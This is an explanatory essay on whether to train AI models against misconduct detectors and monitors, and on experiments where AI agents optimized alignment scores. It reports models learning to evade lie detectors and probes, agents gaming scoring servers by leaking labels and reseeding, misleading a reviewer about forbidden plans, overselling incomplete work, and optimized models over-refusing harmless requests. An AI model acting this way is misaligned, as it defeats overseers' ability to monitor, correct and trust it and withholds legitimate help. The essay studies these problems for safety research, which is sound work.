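Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is fairly easy and half the ideas work, and an 80 percent chance that it is hard and none of them do. On average, 10 percent still work. If the first model passes the test, its chance of being aligned is still 50 percent. But a laboratory that keeps discarding failures will eventually get a pass in the hard case too. In the easy case 90 percent of passing models are aligned, and in the hard case none are. The chance that the laboratory's final model is aligned is therefore 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent.

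Every failure makes the hard case more likely. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth is aligned is only about 6 percent. A laboratory that reports a pass should therefore report how many models it discarded.

Even under these assumptions, discarding failures does better than training against a test that is easy to circumvent, by 18 percent to 10 percent. Correlation between ideas weakens the argument but doesn't reverse it. In practice, developers also use each test result to decide what to try next. This puts some optimization pressure on the test, though usually much less than a penalty at every training step does.

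### Alignment training already uses proxies

Neel Nanda objects to treating detectors as a special case, because all alignment training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, such as the reward-model score in RLHF. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the model revises its answers according to written principles and then trains against a reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behavior but forbid training on its internal activations, and thinks whether to allow the latter depends on experiments that researchers have yet to run.

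*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that this kind of training seems to have worked, since current models are mostly helpful, honest and harmless. That is some evidence for a q well above zero. However, people judge these models largely by their outputs, and the training rewarded outputs that look good to a judge. The essay also lists exceptions that Ryan Greenblatt collected, such as models overselling incomplete work or making their failures less obvious, which a judge that sees only the output would tend to miss.

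Bronson Schoen replied that the important distinction is whether the developers still have a held-out detector. If they train only on behavior, they can check it against the written reasoning. If they also train on the reasoning, they can still look at activations. If they train on activations and the bad behavior disappears, they have no earlier stage left to examine, and the misconduct may just have become harder to see.

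Nanda answered that activations can support more than one detector. Training that ruins linear probes may leave more complex probes intact, and training that ruins a probe for one concept may not affect probes for others. This is a good reason to study the question, but developers still wouldn't know which detectors would survive a particular run. Schoen worries that developers will assume a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise.

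The argument over OpenAI's deliberative alignment shows how little has been measured. This method teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, partly by imitating examples. The original version hides the reasoning from the judge used in the later reinforcement learning, and according to the essay, the method is probably safe. A commenter who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 model from before safety training reported that the reasoning in those versions lacked the extreme repetition of odd phrases found in later ones, but accepted that this did not prove that imitating written reasoning has to make it less legible. Comparing how much misconduct a monitor catches before and after the method is applied would be more informative than either opinion.

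### Stronger detectors and more of them

Training against a detector may produce good behavior if hiding misconduct is harder than behaving well. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects several experiments in which something like this happened.

In *Avoiding AI Deception*, the research organization FAR.AI trained models on preferences between truthful and deceptive answers. The simulated raters preferred deceptive answers when they didn't notice the deception, and a lie detector that reads activations helped label the answers. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, models trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. When it caught more than about 80 percent, they lied less than 25 percent of the time. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also kept lying below 25 percent, as did training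 on a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts.

In a second FAR.AI study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models could earn rewards in coding tasks by writing the expected test results directly into their programs. Training against deception probes often produced models that the probes no longer caught, but combining a large enough probe penalty with strong limits on drift produced honest models.

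Using several monitors may also help. *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* describes an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting hidden flaws in code without alerting a monitor. When Anthropic trained the model against both a code monitor and a reasoning monitor, the model could not use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the reasoning monitor. Its reasoning did help when it was trained against only one of the two.

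Josh Levy makes a similar point about the experiment by Baker and colleagues. The researchers let their training monitor read the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions, so that they could study pressure on the reasoning alone. Levy argues that a monitor that saw everything might have made honest work the easier option. This is a reasonable objection to generalizing the result to all monitors, but nobody has shown that the fuller monitor would have worked.

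Kaufmann and colleagues suggest a way to predict such outcomes. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the model's output and a part that depends on its reasoning, and ask whether the two conflict. In their experiments, the reasoning became harder to monitor when the parts conflicted. They predicted that this would not happen when the parts were unrelated or in agreement. Google's accidental penalty seems to be a case of conflict, since shortcuts could still earn reward for the solution while mentioning them reduced the reward. A reward for readable reasoning would probably conflict less with most tasks.

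Developers can also respond to a flag without penalizing it. They can repair the task so that the shortcut no longer works, which removes the reward for hacking whether or not the model mentions the hack. They can drop the flagged attempts from the training data, although this still selects for hacks that the monitor misses. The essay's preferred option is to have a language model describe the misconduct in general terms and then train on principles that rule it out. According to the essay, this is less likely than a simple penalty to produce hidden misconduct, but it includes no measurements of the difference.

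### Reserving some of the detectors

A laboratory with several detectors can train on some and keep the rest for testing, as the essay recommends. The earlier laboratory, where 10 percent of ideas work, might have two tests, A and B, each as good as the original and with independent errors. If it keeps both for testing and accepts only models that pass both, 90 percent of accepted models are aligned, but it has to train about 11 models for each one it accepts. If it instead trains against A, and this fixes a quarter of the misaligned models that would have failed A, about 30 percent of its models are aligned before it tests them with B. If B is still as good as before, 80 percent of the models that pass it are aligned, and the laboratory trains only about three models for each one it accepts.

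That trade could be attractive when each attempt is expensive. But training against A may also have taught misaligned models to pass B. If 40 percent of them now pass B instead of 10 percent, the chance that an accepted model is aligned drops from 80 percent to 49 percent. Without B, the chance would be 30 percent, so B is still worth using even if it has become less reliable, provided that the laboratory knows it has.

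Commenters on the essay, who were more cautious about training on detectors, argued that a detector kept out of training is also the only way to find out whether training made a model behave better or hide its misconduct better. FAR.AI's researchers, for example, could report that some models had become honest and others evasive because they had a measure of lying that didn't depend on the detector used in training. A developer of a new production model usually has no such measure for the misconduct that matters most, and would see few flags whether the model had become honest or evasive.

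The essay's author replied that developers can also reason about which outcome a training method makes more likely, and that parents don't avoid teaching children good behavior just to keep a fair test of their character. Keeping every realistic situation out of training might also make it harder to get good behavior in those situations. These are fair reasons to train on some detectors, but not to train on all of them. The author concedes that intuitions about training runs are often wrong. Parents can also observe their children for years in situations they never prepared them for.

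### Measuring what the other detectors lose

One commenter proposed an experiment that would replace some of this argument with data. Researchers would take a set of models with known, planted misconduct and train them against one of several detection methods. They would then measure how much less often the misconduct occurs and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the cases that remain.

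An evaluation needs to measure both how often the model misbehaves and how much of that misconduct a reserved monitor catches. Suppose misconduct falls from 40 percent of tasks to 10 percent, and the reserved monitor catches 80 percent of cases before training and 78 percent after. Training has then mostly improved the model's conduct, and the monitor still works. If misconduct falls by the same amount but the monitor catches only 20 percent of cases after training, the model behaves better on average while its remaining misconduct is much harder to find. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful the remaining cases are.

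The researchers would need planted behavior so that they know about every case of misconduct without relying on any of the detectors. They would also have to hold each detector's false-alarm rate fixed, because a detector can catch more cases by flagging more of everything. When training succeeds, fewer cases of misconduct remain, so the measured detection rate is less precise. If misconduct occurs in 10 percent of 1,000 tasks, there are only 100 cases, and a measured detection rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

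A control run with the same training but no detector penalty would show how much worse the detectors get anyway as the model changes. Google's comparable run did this for mentions of hacking. Without it, one could have attributed the whole 61 percent decline to ordinary training.

Probes would make a useful test case because researchers can train against them in two ways. Nanda expects that developers who train against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one afterwards for evaluation. Updating the probe every 100 steps would probably make the training more effective, but Nanda is more concerned that it would leave the model with nothing that probes can easily detect. Running both versions on the same planted misconduct would show how much each one reduces detection, and whether the updated probe improves conduct enough to justify any additional loss of detection.

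## AI researchers given one score to raise in weak-to-strong training

Penalizing a monitor's flags optimizes a score by adjusting a model's weights. Researchers can also optimize a score from outside the training run, by trying many methods and building on the ones that score highest. AI agents can now do this for days at a time. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents working on an alignment problem raised their score almost to its maximum, far above what two human researchers had reached. The agents never received the labels for the test examples used to compute the score, but they could check the score as often as they liked.

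### Learning from a weaker teacher

The agents worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI to study how people might supervise models much more capable than themselves. Someone who can't follow a million lines of complicated code, for instance, can't reliably tell a model whether that code is safe to run. The experiments put a small model in that person's place and use three models in all:

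- The weak teacher is a small model trained on true labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
- The strong student is a larger model trained on the teacher's labels.
- The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, trained on true labels.

The student could simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from text, so the labels may only need to show it which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues found that students consistently did better than their teachers. They measured the improvement by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

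PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling's score − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of the test examples right and the ceiling gets 80 percent. A student that gets 70 percent right has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance on language tasks and GPT-4's when trained on correct labels. Encouraging GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

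PGR is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5 percent for one student trained on safety preferences. If that student was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than its teacher, the gap between teacher and ceiling was only about 0.1 points. The student's transfer to another safety dataset was slightly negative.

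Calculating PGR also requires true labels, which nobody would have when supervising a model on work that people can't judge. Methods for that situation have to work without them and cope with human errors, which may differ from a small model's. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than today's students imitate a small model, so they may copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily.

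### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred.

The researchers removed the true labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent could train students however it liked and send their predictions on the test examples to a separate server, which returned a PGR score. Submissions were unlimited. The agents shared their findings and code, and each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

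Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing and model costs. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the ceiling were 80 percent, the researchers' student would score 64.6 percent and the agents' student 79.4 percent.

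The comparison favored the agents because they could invent new methods and worked for many more hours, while the researchers tuned existing ones. It still shows how much better the agents' methods scored than the ones they started from.

One of those methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong. It first asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being better, but the teacher, which is right 60 percent of the time on such examples, picks B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is better is

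(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27 percent.

The student trains on this corrected probability instead of the teacher's choice. The method then uses the student's predictions to improve its estimate of the teacher's reliability, and repeats the process. The method needs no true labels, so in principle it could work on tasks where nobody has them.

### Test examples that guided the search

The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human preferences. The test included new examples from both, as well as examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The agents therefore could not have reached 0.97 just by having the student memorize its training examples.

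The agents saw a test score after every submission and used it to decide what to try next. As Wen and colleagues put it, "essentially our test set is a validation set". The students trained on the teacher's labels, but the agents searched for methods that scored well on the true labels. The winning method's score in such a search will usually be partly due to luck on those particular examples.

Some agents selected for that luck by training the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training), keeping the student with the best test score, and using it to train the next generation. Choosing a student this way requires true labels. Using several seeds is legitimate if a method averages their predictions, which requires no true labels. Another of the agents' methods did this with 16 seeds and reached 0.93. With a 20-point gap between teacher and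 ceiling, each percentage point of accuracy gained by luck adds 0.05 to PGR.

Agents also learned some true labels from the server by changing individual predictions on the examples they were least sure about and seeing how the score changed. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

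Telling an AI researcher not to overfit its score may not stop it. In a comment on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, one experimenter reports telling Claude that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test set and that it should not overfit the visible scores. Claude's last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the agents' methods became more complicated as PGR rose, which could mean that they were accumulating tricks for one dataset. Complexity increased early on, then barely changed while PGR kept rising. This is some evidence that the agents weren't accumulating tricks, but it can't rule out gains from lucky selection, because choosing a better seed adds no code.

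Burns and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in 2023, because they also scored their methods against true labels many times during development. But they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks, so they could still test whether the methods worked on a model and tasks they had not used to develop them.

### Shortcuts that passed the harder test

Wen and colleagues also built tests for mathematics and coding, in which the student judges whether a proposed solution is correct. They tried to remove patterns that would give away the answers. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so a student couldn't do well just by marking solutions to hard problems as wrong.

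The agents also found that the most common answer to a math problem was often right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and accept the solutions that gave that answer. The coding solutions came from several language models, and the agents learned to group them by model and tell which groups were more often correct. They also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

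The researchers had not predicted any of the agents' hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

Some of these shortcuts would be sensible in ordinary work, since running a program is a better way to check it than asking a small language model. But the experiment stands in for situations where people can't check the answer that way, so a method that relies on it wouldn't help there.

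Each test also had an out-of-distribution part, with data from a different source or of a different difficulty. In mathematics, this part used problems from AIME, an American competition, and in coding it used harder problems from the same collection as the training data. Some high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on this part too, although testing on such data is normally a good way to expose a shortcut.

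This is probably because the new problems did not change the patterns. The most common answer can also be a good guess on competition problems, and a language model's coding style may remain recognizable on harder problems. Chat preferences, by contrast, have no final answer to count and usually no program to run, so they are a much better test of a method that relies on either. Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit, and they recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method that agents find.

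Testing on one new dataset may not be enough to show that a student's gains transfer. Le and colleagues trained a Qwen student on HelpSteer3 with a method designed to improve transfer. The student was more accurate than its teacher on new HelpSteer3 examples and beat it by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback, another collection of judgements about helpfulness. On a third dataset, Anthropic Helpful, it did 2.61 points worse than its teacher, which a test on UltraFeedback alone would have missed.

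### From chat to mathematics and coding

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and tried them on mathematics and coding. They allowed changes to settings but did not let anyone add or remove steps. Anthropic gives the results:

| Method | Mathematics PGR | Coding PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

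The best method scored 0.47 on coding, half its chat score but still about double the human baseline. These results are much better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents had developed both methods using the chat scores. The known shortcuts probably don't explain the results either, since a method designed for chat preferences is unlikely to include a step that counts final answers or runs programs.

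Adjusting the settings may have inflated the results somewhat. If the researchers chose settings by their PGR on the new tasks, they used true labels that a real supervisor would not have. But they had also tuned the older methods by hand, and most of those reached only about 0.2, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain a PGR of 0.94.

The second method failed on coding because it relied heavily on predictions the strong model made before any training, and those were much worse for code than for mathematics. A developer could not have detected this weakness from a high chat score. Whether the method would help on a new task depended on how well the strong model could already do it, which a developer might find hard to judge without true labels.

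### A trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Both transfer tests used small models. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This is a change in the raw score, so it can't be compared with the PGR of 0.97.

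This was the method that corrects the teacher's labels by Bayes' rule. It depends on the strong model having clear preferences of its own, and Wen and colleagues found these too weak on the production data. In the earlier example, suppose the strong model gives answer A a 52 percent chance instead of 80. When the teacher picks B, the corrected probability for B is 58 percent, close to the 60 percent implied by the teacher's choice alone. The student would train on nearly the same labels as without the correction.

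The researchers suspect that the model had useful preferences they failed to draw out. They had asked it to choose A or B in a single token, and it might have done better if it could reason first. That is plausible, but the trial can't distinguish this explanation from a more basic failure of the method. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so any of them could be the cause. The result was within the noise, so there may also have been a small real improvement.

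Anthropic's summary says the large-model trial used the agents' "most effective method", but the researchers' own account identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had reached 0.78 on chat. By that account, the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97 and transferred to both mathematics and coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published two months later, describes the 97 percent result and adds that it "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". A reader could easily conclude that the best method failed on a large model, when it may still work there.

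A useful next trial would run the best method and the label-correcting one on the same data with models of increasing size. If only the label-correcting method stopped working, the likely cause would be its dependence on the strong model's initial preferences. If both stopped working, methods found on small models might not generally work on large ones.

Anthropic also suggests letting agents work with several domains and datasets during the search. That fits a later finding by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that optimizing a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalized (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026).

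### Raising a score and choosing one

The experiment is also evidence about how much alignment research AI agents can do by themselves. *When AI builds itself* presents it as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead classes it with tasks that a program can score, and describes its baseline as a "bounded human comparison". The agents invented methods and designed their own experiments, but people chose the problem and decided what would count as success.

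Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without such a score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits per paper. The agents completed the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents tended to add caveats instead of changing it. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's writing. Still, the contrast suggests that agents can be very good at raising a score but much worse at deciding what evidence would answer a question.

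In the weak-to-strong experiment, people noticed the shortcuts, disqualified the entries and decided to try the methods on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect people to keep doing this work in the early stages of automated alignment research, including judging whether a better score reflects a better model. They warn that people are systematically bad at some of these judgements. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice.

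## Safety benchmarks as the target, with other tests held back

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the researchers had to find out afterwards whether the agents' methods worked beyond the test they had optimized for. Chen and colleagues planned for this problem in a study Anthropic published in August 2026. They asked AI agents to train ten known kinds of misbehavior out of small models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception and reward hacking. Public benchmarks exist for these failures, so the researchers could let the agents optimize for some tests and hold back others.

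For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and wrote a program that trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agent then received a score and could build on the other agents' code and results. The target models were open and had 2 to 7 billion parameters. In total, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

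### One score from several benchmarks

The agents optimized three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the training had closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the target model's score before the agents' training. This works like PGR in the weak-to-strong experiment, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents' total was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

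Suppose a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. The ordinary average is 60 percent, but the geometric mean is zero because one score is zero. Closing 10 percent of the gap on the third benchmark would raise the geometric mean to 43 percent, so an agent gains more by working on its worst benchmark than by perfecting its best.

The winning method for sycophancy closed 68 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 percent on another. Its total was 26 percent, which implies about 8 percent on the third.

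A geometric mean is also very sensitive to noise near zero. With 200 test examples (about the average in the study) and a baseline of 0.5, the standard error of a score is about 3.5 points, or 7 percent of the gap. If a method like the one for sycophancy did not improve the third benchmark at all, a measurement one standard error too high would raise its total from zero to 25 percent. Low totals are therefore weak evidence until another test confirms them.

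### What the agents could not see or change

For each failure, the researchers held back one benchmark and did not tell the agents which one. They stored its data under a separate user account that the agents' programs could not read. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimizing, but the researchers did not show them the test questions.

Another safeguard was meant to catch methods that made a model safer by making it less capable. The researchers tested every trained model on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school math (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval). They disqualified a method if the 95 percent interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval.

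Before a program ran, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read its code. It rejected programs that used benchmark data or trained on answers written by the agent or a larger model, since the target model might then just copy a better-behaved one. The agent also had to describe its method and reasons in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the score, so that it could not invent a rationale for a lucky result. A second monitor compared the paper with the code.

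Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool. One language model, the auditor, simulates a situation and converses with the model under test, and another, the judge, grades the transcript (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*). Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. The auditor invented new situations for each failure, and the judge scored the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Finally, the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

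From the leading methods, the researchers chose the one with the best score on the held-out benchmark to test with Petri. They therefore call that benchmark a validation set for this choice and Petri the test. Their main held-out results avoid the problem of choosing and scoring a method on the same benchmark, because they come from the method that ranked first on the agents' own score. The larger-model results avoid it only partly, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the method and then to score a larger model.

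### Results on the other tests

The totals varied widely, and so did the distance between the held-out benchmarks and the ones the agents optimized:

| Failure | Total on optimized benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | A different deception benchmark |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Attacks on an agent that uses tools |
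| Jailbreaks | 67% | A different jailbreak benchmark |
| Social bias | 60% | A new task with different occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another part of an optimized benchmark |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from an optimized benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises over several turns |

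The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten held-out benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for privacy and power seeking, where the held-out test was another part of the target benchmark, so a model could do well by learning habits specific to that benchmark's format. Petri tested every failure in a way less similar to the target benchmarks, and the selected methods improved Petri scores in almost every case.

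How much they improved was hard to predict from the totals. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the agents' leaderboard, using 100 three-turn conversations for each:

| Model | Petri score, prompt injection | Petri score, deception |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents' training | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Method near the bottom | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 5.6 | 7.0 |
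| Method near the middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Winning method | 2.1 | 5.7 |

The winning methods had similar benchmark totals, 79 percent for prompt injection and 82 percent for deception. On Petri, taking 1 as a perfect score, the prompt injection method closed about 86 percent of the gap and the deception method only about 28 percent. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the benchmark totals, because Petri grades the worst moment of a conversation. Still, there was no reason to expect from the totals that one method would carry over so much better than the other. One possible reason the deception method carried over less well is that all three of its benchmarks were parts of a single one, called MASK.

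Methods with higher totals had better Petri scores only up to about the middle of the leaderboard. Above that, further optimization improved the Petri score little or not at all. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to tell a plateau from slow improvement, and the small target models may also have been close to the safest behavior they could learn. The lowest-ranked method for deception had a positive total but left the model worse than it was without training.

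Two further runs showed more clearly that choosing a method by its total can miss the one that does better under Petri. The researchers repeated the searches for methods to reduce sycophancy and power seeking, but accepted only methods that a language model rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the best total rose from 23 to 34 percent, but under Petri the new method did worse than the old one and barely better than the original model. For power seeking, both methods scored 41 percent, but the new one was far safer under Petri.

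The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and taking the best of about 150 scored methods inflates the agents' result, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

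### Optimizing only one benchmark

The researchers tested whether using several benchmarks mattered by having a team of agents optimize only one, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent on the two others from the main experiment, so it made the model worse on the last of these.

But the same method closed 69.4 percent of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main experiment held out. InjecAgent looks like a demanding test, since it puts the attack in the output of a tool that an agent uses. A team that optimized one benchmark and checked the result only on InjecAgent would have concluded that its method generalized. A conclusion about generalization can therefore depend heavily on which held-out benchmark a team chooses.

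The researchers ran a larger version with jailbreaks, in which three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 percent of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2 percent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 percent on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three other refusal benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, one of these scores rose and two fell.

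In this experiment, a model could easily raise a single score by refusing more requests, so the researchers also rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless ones. The methods that failed this check closed 80.1 percent of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6 percent for those that passed. One model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests.

Optimizing for several benchmarks makes such shortcuts harder, but the main experiment doesn't show how many are enough. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will lead to methods that generalize.

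### Losses that passed the ability check

IFEval scores fell on all ten failures. If each score were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of ten falls would be 1 in 1,024. Some failures share a target model and therefore a baseline, so the results aren't fully independent, but noise is still unlikely to explain all ten.

The ability check missed these losses because it counted a drop only if the two scores' confidence intervals did not overlap. If each interval extends w points on either side of its score, the drop has to exceed 2w. The usual test for a difference between two independent scores requires a drop of only √2 × w, because both scores are unlikely to be off by as much as w in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues estimate that their check missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so the usual test would have missed only those smaller than about 8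 to 9.

IFEval scores fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points for the methods targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The usual test would probably have flagged all five. The method for reward hacking, which had the highest total, also lost 10 points on grade-school math.

The weaker instruction following measured by IFEval may have contributed to some of the safety gains. A model that follows instructions less reliably will also obey fewer malicious instructions hidden in a document. This would improve scores on both the held-out benchmark and Petri's prompt injection measure, so agreement between them can't rule out this explanation.

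Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the study, that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. This is fairer than "preserving general capability", but the claim still covers only knowledge, math and instruction following.

### Attempts to cheat

After the experiments, a monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 review the suspicious cases. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent's method imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.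 Some cases involved more than one of these.

Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result, so the cheating that the monitor found can't explain the gains.

The attempts reveal a gap in the safeguards. Some agents described the format of a benchmark in detail although the researchers had never shown them its questions. Public benchmarks are easy to find online, and a language model may remember them from its training. Keeping the test data in a locked account prevents an agent from copying exact answers, but not from writing training examples that resemble the test.

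The 2.4 percent figure includes only the cheating that the monitor could recognize. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

### When Petri became the target

In the experiments above, Petri was a good test because the agents never received its scores. Chen and colleagues also ran three experiments in which the agents optimized a Petri audit directly. They used larger models and scored ten kinds of misbehavior together, so that a method couldn't improve its score by reducing one kind while making another much worse.

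Two of the experiments used open models, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion, and 12 agents worked on each experiment for a week. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. The researchers rejected models that produced nonsense, refused harmless requests more often, or showed more signs of detecting that they were being tested.

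For the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest combined score was 48.0, but that version failed the extra check on refusals because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version to pass every check scored 21.6, and its refusal rate was at the permitted limit. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had failed the refusal check. Without that check, the agents could have more than doubled their reported result, largely by making the model less helpful.

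In the third experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8 closes 72 percent.

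That 65 percent is the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out test for this trial. The seven-point difference probably understates how far the trial fell short, because the researchers chose the solution that scored best on this audit from more than 50, whereas Anthropic presumably trained the released model for much more than the audit measures. Anthropic says the winning data made the procedure roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment training, but this compares training aimed at fixing ten measured failures with training that has to prepare a model for general use.

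Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment and that Petri is only a proxy for behavior in real use. They also note that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is an important omission because developers would normally train an early checkpoint further. Bowkis and colleagues warn more generally that people can combine even correct results into an overconfident safety assessment, which would be easy to do with ten good scores.

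No outside group appears to have checked the trial. Anthropic has released the agents' research system, so others can repeat the experiments on open models, but they would need access to the early checkpoint to check this result.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Anthropic study, shows why a separate test is needed. The researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from choosing blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior on the evaluation from 22 to 15 percent, and adding better reasoning to the answers reduced it to about 3 percent. But this kind of direct training did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated audits.

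Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice worked better. It produced the same improvement on the original evaluation with 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Sonnet 5's version of Opus 4.8 still needs a test unlike the audit it was trained to pass.

### Models that anticipate the grader

A held-out test can still mislead if the model has learned to do what it believes graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on such beliefs. When the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers, so an ordinary honesty test can't distinguish them.

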